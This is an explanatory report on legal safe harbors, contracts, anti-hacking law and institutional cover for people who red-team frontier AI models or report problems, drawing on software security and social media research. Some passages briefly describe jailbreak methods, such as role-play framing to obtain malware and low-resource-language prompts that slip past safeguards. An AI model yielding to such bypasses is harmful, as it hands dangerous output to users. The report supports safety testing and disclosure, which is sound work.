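# Safe harbors and institutional cover for people who test frontier AI systems and report problems

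## What people who test AI systems risk, and what can protect them

Safe harbors and institutional cover protect people who look for faults in AI systems or report them. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that people won't be punished for conduct that meets stated conditions. Institutional cover is the lawyers, money, standing and contracts that an organization can provide to shield a person from reprisal. Both matter most for frontier AI, the most capable current models, because a few companies control access to those models and bad findings hurt the same companies.

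In July 2023 many of the companies signed commitments at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, looked at seven leading developers and found that none had comprehensive protections for such work and that their terms of service prohibited much of it.

### Three groups and what they can lose

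Outside researchers test released systems without a contract with the developer. Many are academics, and they usually work through ordinary customer accounts. Much of their work is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some results, such as requests in less widely used languages that get past a model's safeguards and ways of removing the safeguards through a developer's own customization service. A researcher who breaks the developer's rules can lose the account, as has already happened at several companies. Other projects often depend on that account, so a ban can also stop work that broke no rules. A lawsuit is less likely but more expensive, and prosecution is at least conceivable.

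Third-party evaluators are organizations that assess a developer's models or practices, usually under an agreement. OpenAI describes three kinds of work: independent tests in risk areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own testing methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. Evaluators can get much deeper access than customers do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access like an employee's.

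An evaluator of this kind has permission to test, so it has more reason to worry about losing the next contract than about being banned for breaking the terms of service. Developers grant access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chan attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar criticism through a fictional evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will end the invitations. A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, and the evaluator may never learn why. People in the field also worry about lawsuits and lost funding. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an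 open letter from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, asks for protection against both and for limits on non-disclosure agreements.

Employees of AI companies see internal test results, security incidents and arguments before a release that the other two groups mostly do not. They may report a problem to a manager, the board, a regulator or the press. They risk losing their jobs and their equity (shares or options that often vest over several years), and AI companies have dismissed employees after such complaints. An employee who takes documents or speaks publicly may also face a claim for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

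### What the rules forbid

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account and asks a chatbot for malware, and the chatbot refuses. The researcher then presents the request as part of a role-play, and the chatbot complies. In the United States, three sets of rules could apply to this test.

When users open an account, they accept the terms of service as a contract. The terms normally include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and a user who violates it breaches the contract. The developer may then close the account or sue. Red-teaming tests try to produce forbidden output, so researchers who run them breach the contract almost by definition, whatever their motive. Stanford HAI noted that company policies did not let researchers "jailbreak" ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, meaning use prompts to bypass their safeguards, even to assess threats to national security.

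The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. As *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) summarizes it, the act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, exceeding authorized access, and causing damage to a computer without authorization. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The difficulty has always been what "authorization" means. If a website's terms define what is authorized, breaking them could be a federal offense. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in violation of its terms might be enough by itself to violate the CFAA, depending on where in the country the case was heard.

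The Supreme Court removed most of that danger in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) summarizes the ruling as holding that people who already have some access to a system do not violate the act merely by using that access in ways the owner dislikes. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It is a stretch to say that the user with the role-play prompt hacked the model, because the user asked a question and the model answered it, with no password stolen or code broken.

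Testers still face some legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier* treats whether the act covers attacks on AI as an open question. It also finds that plaintiffs have begun to bring other claims over conduct the Court put outside the act, such as breach of contract and trespass to chattels (interference with property, here a server). The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring criminal charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing done to find or fix a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A test for racial bias or hate speech does not obviously fit that definition.

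Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, and a login page or a content filter might count as such a measure. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions to people whom the ban prevents from making lawful uses of a work. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) sets out the procedure.

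In that 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI, and supporters asked to widen it to other harmful outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusal, largely because the research did not appear to break the law. A password does control access, and breaking into the login system would bypass it, but a researcher who logs in with valid credentials does not, even on a second account opened after a ban. Limits on the number of requests per minute slow users down but do not require any key. Safety filters ordinarily let through an almost endless variety of prompts, and the system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other.

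The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had backed the petition, welcomed this reasoning, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy presented the refusal as a partial win. But the reasoning is an agency's interpretation of a thin record, and a court could disagree. The U.S. Copyright Office is now taking comments on the next set of exemptions in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

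For the role-play test, then, the contract is the rule that most plainly applies. Its everyday sanction, closing the account, needs no judge.

### Forms of protection

The available protections differ in who can grant them and whom they bind.

| Protection | Who grants it | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue (legal safe harbor) | The developer | That developer | Prosecution, suits by others, account bans |
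| Promise not to suspend accounts (technical safe harbor) | The developer | That developer | Lawsuits and prosecution |
| Statutory immunity | A legislature | Anyone who might sue; prosecutors too, if the law covers crimes | Lost access, lost work |
| Ban on retaliation | A legislature, or a company by contract | The employer or contracting company | The person usually suffers first and must then prove the motive |
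| Indemnity (someone else pays) | An employer, university, funder or insurer | Whoever agreed to pay | Bans, criminal penalties, lost time |
| Confidentiality | Whoever receives the report | The recipient | The facts reported may identify the source |
| Reward | A developer or a government | Whoever offered it | Every penalty stays in place |
| Institutional cover | A university, nonprofit, news organization or other employer | That organization, as far as its contract or its nerve extends | The organization may withdraw it |

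A developer's promise not to sue has legal effect. In the model text that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the developer declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA, gives up DMCA claims and waives the conflicting parts of its own terms. Each clause removes an element the developer would need to win a case, but none of them binds the government. Some outputs are illegal to produce knowingly, whatever the reason, and a company cannot waive criminal liability. Protection there has to come from a statute or from a prosecutors' policy, which is quicker to adopt than a statute but easier to revoke.

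Confidentiality can protect a source when a regulator keeps their name secret, but it can also protect a company from disclosures by an evaluator who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

### A simple model of the decision

A rough model helps in judging which of these protections would change what anybody does. A person tests or reports if

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + E

where B is the benefit the person expects, each L is the size of a feared penalty, each p is the probability that the person attaches to it, and E is the effort. B includes whatever satisfaction the person takes in making a system safer. It leaves out most of the benefit to the public, which is one reason that people may do less testing than would be useful, and the reason for offering rewards.

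The following numbers are invented. A researcher values a finished study at $10,000 and the effort it takes at $2,000. The researcher sees a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000 to defend, for an expected cost of $10,000. The researcher also sees a 40 percent chance of losing the account, which would set back other projects by $30,000 and so adds $12,000 to the expected cost. A second researcher is in the same position, except that an employer pays the legal bills, so a lawsuit would cost only $20,000 in time and worry. A technical safe harbor would cut the perceived chance of losing the account to 5 percent.

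| Situation (invented figures) | Lawsuit | Account loss | Effort | Total cost | Benefit | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Employer pays legal costs | $1,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Lone researcher with technical safe harbor | $10,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $13,500 | $10,000 | No |
| Employer pays, with technical safe harbor | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 | $10,000 | Yes |

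Even if the employer pays nine-tenths of the expected legal cost, the study still does not happen, because the researcher's fear of losing the account is enough to stop it. The technical safe harbor also fails alone, because it protects the account but leaves the full legal cost in place. Each measure would therefore look useless if evaluated by itself, even though the two together would let the study go ahead.

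The U.S. Copyright Office faced this problem when it considered a petition for an exemption from Section 1201. The exemption would have removed one legal threat but left the developers' contracts and account bans in place. A lawyer opposing the petition told the hearing that if fear of breaching the terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter". The Office agreed that the companies' control of their own platforms was the real obstacle. Its record included a team that cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. The same team reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so the risk varied between companies.

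The probabilities in the model are researchers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a lawsuit is one in a thousand. Its expected cost is then $200, which brings the total for the lone researcher with a technical safe harbor to $3,700, low enough that the researcher should run the test. But a researcher who believes the chance is 5 percent will not run it. With these figures, the belief would have to fall below 3.25 percent to change that decision. A credible statement that the law does not cover this kind of test might lower it that far without any change in the law. The U.S. Copyright Office also worried about the reverse effect, that an unnecessary exemption could suggest that everything outside it was illegal. Even a generous protection does not change p, the researcher's estimate of the chance of a lawsuit, if researchers have not heard of it or do not trust it.

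The arithmetic probably understates the value of institutional cover. It treats a 5 percent chance of a $200,000 bill as equivalent to a certain $10,000 bill, but the risk is much worse for someone without savings. A university or a large nonprofit can survive a $200,000 bill. The same inequality applies to evaluators and employees, but with different penalties, and free legal defense may do little for an employee who mainly fears losing unvested shares.

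Older fields tried many of these protections before AI companies did. We can compare their experience by asking whom each protection covers, against whom, who decides whether the conduct qualified, and what people did differently afterwards. Even a generously worded protection can fail if the wrong party decides who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the security-research policies of Meta and Anthropic gave the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, even though the findings might embarrass that company. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that a researcher could defend in court. Changes in behavior are the hardest to establish, because there is little evidence of research that people were too afraid to start. The Copyright Office found no concrete example of an AI study abandoned for fear of Section 1201, but Longpre and colleagues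 acknowledge that their own observations come from people who chose to do safety research and leave out those deterred by the risk. Counts of reports filed or tests published before and after a protection took effect are better evidence than testimony about fear.

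## Software security research: from lawsuits to safe harbors

Software security has the longest record of legal conflict between outside testers and the owners of what they test. Researchers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, in other people's products and websites, and usually report them to the owner. Owners often used to respond with legal threats. Many now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws, and promise not to sue people who follow it.

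### Lawsuits and prosecutions

In August 2008, three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal judge ordered them not to give the talk. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge let the order lapse, reasoning that speaking to an audience probably did not amount to sending harmful code to a computer.

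In 2024, Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher who had told reporters that data stolen from the city was readable, contrary to what the mayor had said. The ransomware group Rhysida had attacked the city and leaked the data. *Research Threats*, a public list of such cases on the disclose.io website, records four claims by the city, none of them under the CFAA: damages for criminal acts, invasion of privacy, negligence and civil conversion (wrongfully taking property). More than a year after the city sued, the case was still waiting for its final pretrial conference.

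The same list includes a German programmer who analyzed software for a customer, found a vulnerability and reported it. The vendor, Modern Solution, denied the problem. In January 2024 the list recorded that a court had fined the programmer 3,000 euros for unauthorized access to other people's computers and for spying on data.

### How the law narrowed in the United States

Academics who study online discrimination sued the US government in 2016 to find out whether their research was a crime. Two of them, at Northeastern University, wanted to open accounts for fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to see whether the sites treated people differently by race or sex, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms of service does not by itself violate the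 CFAA. Because this meant the planned research was not a crime under the act, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. Other courts did not have to follow the ruling.

They do have to follow *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided the next year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access. The majority said a person does that by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them, and it compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A footnote left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

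The ruling helps researchers who study a platform through an ordinary account more than those who look for vulnerabilities. Someone who changes a number in a web address and sees another customer's records has arguably accessed information that was off limits, even if the site's access controls were faulty. Much security research consists of showing that such access is possible.

Section 1201 of the DMCA was a separate problem because it restricts bypassing software locks, which researchers often have to do before they can examine the software. Its permanent exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, at first only for consumer devices, cars and some medical devices. The Librarian removed the limits on device type in 2018 and dropped a condition that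 the research break no other law in 2021. The exemption does not cover distributing tools that break locks. It is also limited to research on security flaws, and in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI bias research.

The Department of Justice's 2022 policy on CFAA charges uses a similar three-part definition. Researchers must access a computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of security flaws. They must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". They must also use the results "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. Someone who finds flaws to extort the owner does not meet the definition, even if they call it research. Under the policy, breaking a restriction in a website's terms is not enough for a charge.

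Federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before they bring any CFAA charge. If the section advises against the charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and in some cases they need the deputy's approval. This means that specialists with no stake in the product under test judge whether a researcher acted in good faith.

The policy may have changed what researchers believed more than what prosecutors did. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at the time that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting such work. *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, likewise described the change as formalizing a longstanding position. Two-thirds of hackers expected the policy to increase their protection, according to a press release from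 HackerOne, which runs disclosure programs for other organizations.

The policy does not affect civil liability under the CFAA, according to *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a law firm's note on Mondaq. A company can therefore still sue over research that no federal prosecutor would charge. Many states also have their own version of the act, according to teaching slides from MIT, and state prosecutors do not answer to the Justice Department. Because the policy is an internal instruction, a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

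*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarizes accounts from dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, along with lawyers and others who support them. Some researchers doubted that improvements would last when they rested on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. The legal risk they mentioned most often was contract law, ahead of the CFAA and the DMCA, because essential research often breaks a product's terms of service. *Van Buren* and the charging policy don't release researchers from those contracts.

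### What a standard safe harbor promises

The company that wrote the contract can waive it. Many companies do this with standard wording, such as HackerOne's widely available *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*. The 2022 statement copies the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research almost word for word. A company that adopts the statement makes several commitments.

The company declares good-faith research to be "authorized activity," wording meant to defeat a CFAA claim, as in the model text from Longpre and colleagues. It also promises not to take legal action against the researcher or report them. To address Section 1201, the promise extends to bypassing the technical measures that protect the applications in the program.

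**Waiver of terms.** The company waives any restriction in its terms of service or acceptable use policy that conflicts with good-faith research. Without this clause, a company that had given up its hacking claim could still sue for breach of contract.

If a third party takes legal action against a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. That could be valuable evidence, but the commitment doesn't cover the researcher's legal fees. The company also cannot authorize tests on infrastructure that belongs to others, which is a serious gap because many websites run on rented servers.

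The promise covers research done while the program is active, provided the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines. The statement does not promise to keep the researcher's account open. This omission matters much more to someone whose only access is through an account than to someone who can buy a device and take it apart at home.

HackerOne explains on a separate page how a good safe harbor should work. It should apply by default to all good-faith, ethically disclosed research. Some companies protect only people who accept certain terms when they submit a report, which leaves it unclear whether their earlier testing is protected. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, and if it disagrees with the researcher, both should look to best practices and standards. The company also may not withdraw the protection retroactively. Otherwise a researcher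 could meet every condition, report an embarrassing flaw and then lose the protection in the dispute that followed.

These principles appear in HackerOne's explanation, but the short statement that companies adopt does not spell out the last two and names no arbitrator. A researcher who relied on the principles in court would have to persuade a judge that they show what the statement means. The principles are still more favorable to researchers than what some large companies offer. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reserves "the sole right" to decide whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. IBM (2025) requires researchers to comply with a list of duties, such as stopping as soon as they encounter sensitive data. It also allows itself a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to make repairs before they publish.

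GitHub protects researchers against third parties better than HackerOne's clause, which helps only after a lawsuit has begun. If a report affects another company's service, GitHub will share the report's content only after that company has promised in writing not to sue or call the police, which prevents some lawsuits. GitHub also will not pass on the researcher's name without the researcher's written permission.

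In 2022, companies had to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor. It is now the default for new programs, and HackerOne offers a separate version for AI research.

### Protection by statute in Europe

A statute can bind a prosecutor, which no company's promise could have done in the German case. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, another disclose.io page, lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as the European Union members whose legislation protects security research within specific limits. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also urges all member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability, but leaves the method to national law.

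Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, even when a system's owner did not invite them. They must act without intent to harm, do only what is needed to confirm the flaw, and report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They may not publish it without the center's consent. Portugal added similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers there must report immediately, may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and must delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. Phishing and attacks that overload a system remain crimes whatever the motive.

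These laws protect people against many more potential opponents than a company's promise does, and the company does not decide who qualifies. They also require more of the researcher. Under the Belgian rule, a public agency controls publication, which would be awkward for someone whose finding embarrasses the government. In either country, a researcher who misses a condition is again subject to ordinary criminal law.

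Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no comparable protection. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defense for researchers. In July 2026 Pisaniello and colleagues still listed the act among laws whose definitions of computer crime appear to cover much good-faith research.

### What researchers say about fear

None of this shows that protection changes what researchers do. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted that the famous lawsuits are "inherently anecdotal" and that skeptics have used this in their arguments. Surveys cover more researchers, but mostly those who stayed in the field.

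The best-known survey came out of a process that began in 2015 at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Volunteers from companies, government and civil society posted questions online and received 414 responses from researchers in 51 countries. The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60 percent selected concern about being threatened with legal action as a reason for hesitation when they considered reporting a vulnerability. Respondents could select more than one reason.

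That figure measures hesitation, though people often cite it as proof of a chilling effect. In the same survey, 92 percent generally reported flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner or an intermediary and agreeing on when to publish. Only 4 percent typically kept flaws to themselves. The group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier as such, though it might push researchers away from their usual way of reporting. The group also expected a bias toward people who had dealt with disclosure before, and anyone who had quit the field out of fear was unlikely to answer.

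Bug hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, seem to worry less about legal threats. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, then had 159 hunters rate the 54 resulting factors and interviewed 24 people. Among the challenges, hunters rated poor communication most important and legal threats second to last. Yet the interviews and ratings also showed that safe harbors mattered to them. Hunters may pick programs that have already promised not to sue them, which would explain both results. But the researchers recruited most of their raters from people with public reports on the two largest bounty platforms, so the low ranking is weak evidence about anyone working without an invitation.

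*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a more recent survey, asked about actual threats and received answers from 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, all self-selected. Of the researchers, 52 percent had received a legal threat. Only 8 percent of the threatened respondents reported a lawsuit, and 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Across the whole sample, 44 percent said fear of threats had affected what they did, but those threats included ones from criminals.

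Doe and Whittaker found cases in which an employer withdrew research to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, and one researcher delayed publication because the company would not have supported a fight. Pisaniello and colleagues heard more complaints than praise about institutional lawyers, although some universities had defended their researchers well. People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. One lawyer said that merely appearing for a client was often "enough to make them go away". This evidence suggests that institutional cover can stop a weak threat with little effort if the lawyer is there to protect the researcher, but a university's lawyer represents the university.

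These interviews also provide the strongest testimony of a chilling effect. Researchers described abandoning projects, avoiding whole areas and stockpiling, which means keeping vulnerabilities secret for fear of the consequences of reporting them. One said they had been offered a large sum for a stockpile and their silence, and had refused. We know from the interviews that such things happen, but not how often, because Pisaniello and colleagues did not set out to measure that.

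### Report counts at US agencies

In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which ordered every civilian federal agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy by March 2021. Each agency had to promise in its policy not to pursue legal action against anyone who made a good-faith effort to follow it. In July 2021 CISA opened a shared platform where researchers could find the agencies' policies and submit reports. The company Bugcrowd checked the reports and passed valid ones on to the agencies.

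CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) compared agencies in the quarter before they joined the platform and the quarter after.

| Average per agency | Quarter before joining | Quarter after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 3 | 70 |
| Valid vulnerabilities | 1 | 16 |

The comparison is useful because an agency that had complied with the directive had made its legal promise before it joined, and joining did not require it to pay anyone. Joining made the policy easy for researchers to find and meant that someone would read their reports. Before that, a legal promise on an obscure government page apparently did very little. The Labor Department told CISA that its policy had "hardly received any" attention from researchers until the department joined.

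Some of the increase may come from better counting, because CISA, which runs the platform, took the figures partly from agencies' own returns and partly from the platform. The first quarter may also have attracted people looking for easy finds, and most of the additional reports were not valid. But the increase lasted beyond a single quarter. According to Bugcrowd's *CISA's VDP Platform Annual Report Explained*, the platform identified 1,094 valid vulnerabilities in 2023, 82 percent more than the year before, while the number of participating agencies also grew.

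The platform may also have made the legal promise more believable. One hunter quoted in CISA's report praised the platform for providing "the appropriate safe harbor" for testing government systems. Joining made reporting easier and probably also lowered the perceived chance of a lawsuit, but the counts cannot separate these two effects.

The Pentagon's program has run for longer. In 2016 the Defense Department invited hackers to a paid contest, Hack the Pentagon, where they found nearly 140 vulnerabilities in 24 days for about $100,000. It then opened a permanent program, under which it offers researchers recognition but no payment and promises not to pursue those who follow the rules. The early monthly figures below come from The Record's *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*, and the later ones from SC Media and the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026*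 (2026).

| Period | Reports per month | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | About 300 | Public websites and applications |
| Fiscal 2020 | 900 to 1,200 | The pandemic begins |
| Fiscal 2021 | 2,000 | Program extends to all publicly accessible systems |
| 2022 | About 610 | Wider scope continues |
| 2023 | About 420 | Wider scope continues |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 232 to 409 | Wider scope continues |

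The monthly figures for fiscal 2020 and 2021 are probably peaks. If they were averages, those two years would account for about 35,000 of the 45,000 reports the program had processed by early 2023, leaving about 10,000 for all other years, including 7,349 in 2022. Still, reports clearly rose steeply and then fell. The program's director attributed the rise to the wider scope and to hackers being stuck at home during the pandemic. But the monthly count returned to roughly its early level while the scope stayed wide, so free time or the novelty of new targets probably explains much of the surge.

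Neither changes in legal protection nor payment can explain it, because the program promised the same protection throughout and never paid for reports. The safe harbor may still be why anyone reported at all. The Record spoke to a student in India who preferred cash rewards but valued being able to report safely. The student said that some hackers who used to deface Pentagon websites now send in reports.

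Payment appears to affect which flaws people look for more than how many reports they send. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) studied an increase in Google's rewards and estimated an elasticity of 0.206, which means that doubling payments would yield about 20 percent more bugs a month. The response was much stronger for high-value bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites earlier work that also found little additional supply from higher bounties, and infers that reputation is the larger part of the reward. However, the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey ranked money and learning at the top and reputation near the bottom. People may understate how much they care about reputation, or the two groups of hunters may differ.

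The evidence suggests that organizations receive more reports when the invitation to report is easy to find and someone responds. Similarly, 70 percent of the NTIA group's respondents expected communication in return for a report, and only 15 percent expected money. A published policy does not guarantee a response. In November 2025, the Commerce Department OIG's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* found that the department's disclosure program was "not fully effective".

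No one has yet measured the effect of a safe harbor by itself, because the agencies introduced it together with an invitation or before they began counting. Researchers could run a better test on HackerOne's programs, some of which adopted the company's standard text years after they opened. They could compare the reports those programs received before and after adopting it with the reports at similar programs that did not change their terms.

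## Social media research: when universities and nonprofits stood behind researchers, and when they did not

Social media researchers, like outside testers of AI models, usually depend on an account with the company they study. Between 2020 and 2024, three groups of these researchers came under attack from a company or politicians. All three had lawyers, but their research fared very differently.

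### The Ad Observatory at New York University

Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University, and Damon McCoy, a professor there, studied political advertising on Facebook. The company offered researchers an archive of political ads. The archive left out how advertisers had targeted the ads, and the NYU team found that it was also missing tens of thousands of them, according to *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), by Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight Institute, a free-speech law group at Columbia University. The NYU team therefore asked Facebook users to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads each volunteer saw, along with limited, anonymous information about how they were targeted.

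About two weeks before the US election of November 2020, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, saying the extension broke its ban on automated data collection. The researchers refused to disable it, and in August 2021 Facebook closed their accounts. Facebook said it had acted to stop unauthorized scraping (copying data from a site by automated means) and to protect people's privacy, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021).

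Facebook also said it was complying with rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC rejected that explanation in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*. Facebook's response also poorly matched its complaint. The Markup, a news organization that ran a similar browser project, noted that Facebook had taken no action against the extension. Facebook had instead closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use its public research tools.

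The researchers had good institutional cover against a lawsuit. NYU supported them publicly, and the Knight Institute represented them in their personal capacities, so they had lawyers who worked for them rather than for the university. Facebook never sued. But neither NYU nor the lawyers could restore their access to the political ad archive or CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, wrote that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the attack on the US Capitol. Some of the work continued because volunteers could still donate data, and in December 2021 the team published an audit of how well Facebook identified political ads.

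### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) reports on hate speech and misinformation. In February 2023 it estimated that ten accounts reinstated after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X sued CCDH that July, claiming that the group's publications had led advertisers to pause their campaigns, and asked for at least tens of millions of dollars in damages.

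X based its claims on how CCDH had obtained data. It sued for breach of contract because CCDH had scraped posts through Twitter's search function, and the terms of service prohibited scraping. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed the European Climate Foundation's login to Brandwatch, a company that licenses posts from X and helps customers analyze them. X claimed that this violated the CFAA and interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch.

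Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* in March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Breyer, 2024). He relied mainly on California's anti-SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) statute, which lets people sued over speech on a public issue ask for an early dismissal. The plaintiff must then show that the claim will probably succeed.

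The contract claim failed on damages. X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading CCDH's publications, but it had never alleged that those publications were defamatory. X proposed to claim the cost of responding to the scraping instead. Breyer rejected that too, partly because nobody could have foreseen such costs when CCDH accepted the terms in 2019.

The anti-SLAPP statute does not apply to federal claims, so Breyer considered the CFAA claim separately. Following *Van Buren*, he required a loss from technological harm, such as corrupted files. He dismissed the claim because X had spent its money on an internal investigation and lawyers, and the data was on Brandwatch's servers. He did not decide whether using someone else's login was unauthorized access. The decision does not give researchers a general license to scrape. A platform would be harder to defeat if it sued promptly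 over the technical burden of scraping and left the published findings out of its complaint.

CCDH still had to pay for its defense. MediaPost's *Anti-Hate Speech Group Seeks Reimbursement From Musk For Failed Lawsuit* reports that it asked the court to make X reimburse $318,158 for about 500 hours of legal work. The request covered only the anti-SLAPP arguments, in a case that ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence. California's statute allows a winning defendant to recover such fees, but a small organization has to find the money first. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) said the suit aimed partly to run up its costs and distract it from its work.

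X appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled as of the last update to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. More than three years after X sued, CCDH has won once but is still in court. It has kept publishing reports about X, including one in 2024 on Musk's misleading posts about the election.

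The suit may have affected other people more. Breyer cites a survey, taken from a brief supporting CCDH, in which 167 academics and researchers reported diverting, stalling or canceling more than 100 studies of X. Over half said they feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. Because the survey counted projects, it comes closer to measuring changed behavior than the security surveys that asked about hesitation. But X had also ended researchers' free access to its data in early 2023, which would have stopped many studies without any lawsuit, so the figures don't show how many studies stopped because of fear alone.

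A defense that works in one country may also be of little help in another. X sued a second nonprofit, Media Matters, in both the United States and Ireland over its reports about content on the platform. A California judge ordered X to stop the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

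### The Stanford Internet Observatory

CCDH's leaders decided for themselves whether to keep going, but at a university that decision partly belongs to people who do not do the research. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of social platforms, ran the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington. The partnership tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Critics accused it of being a front that the government used to suppress speech it disliked.

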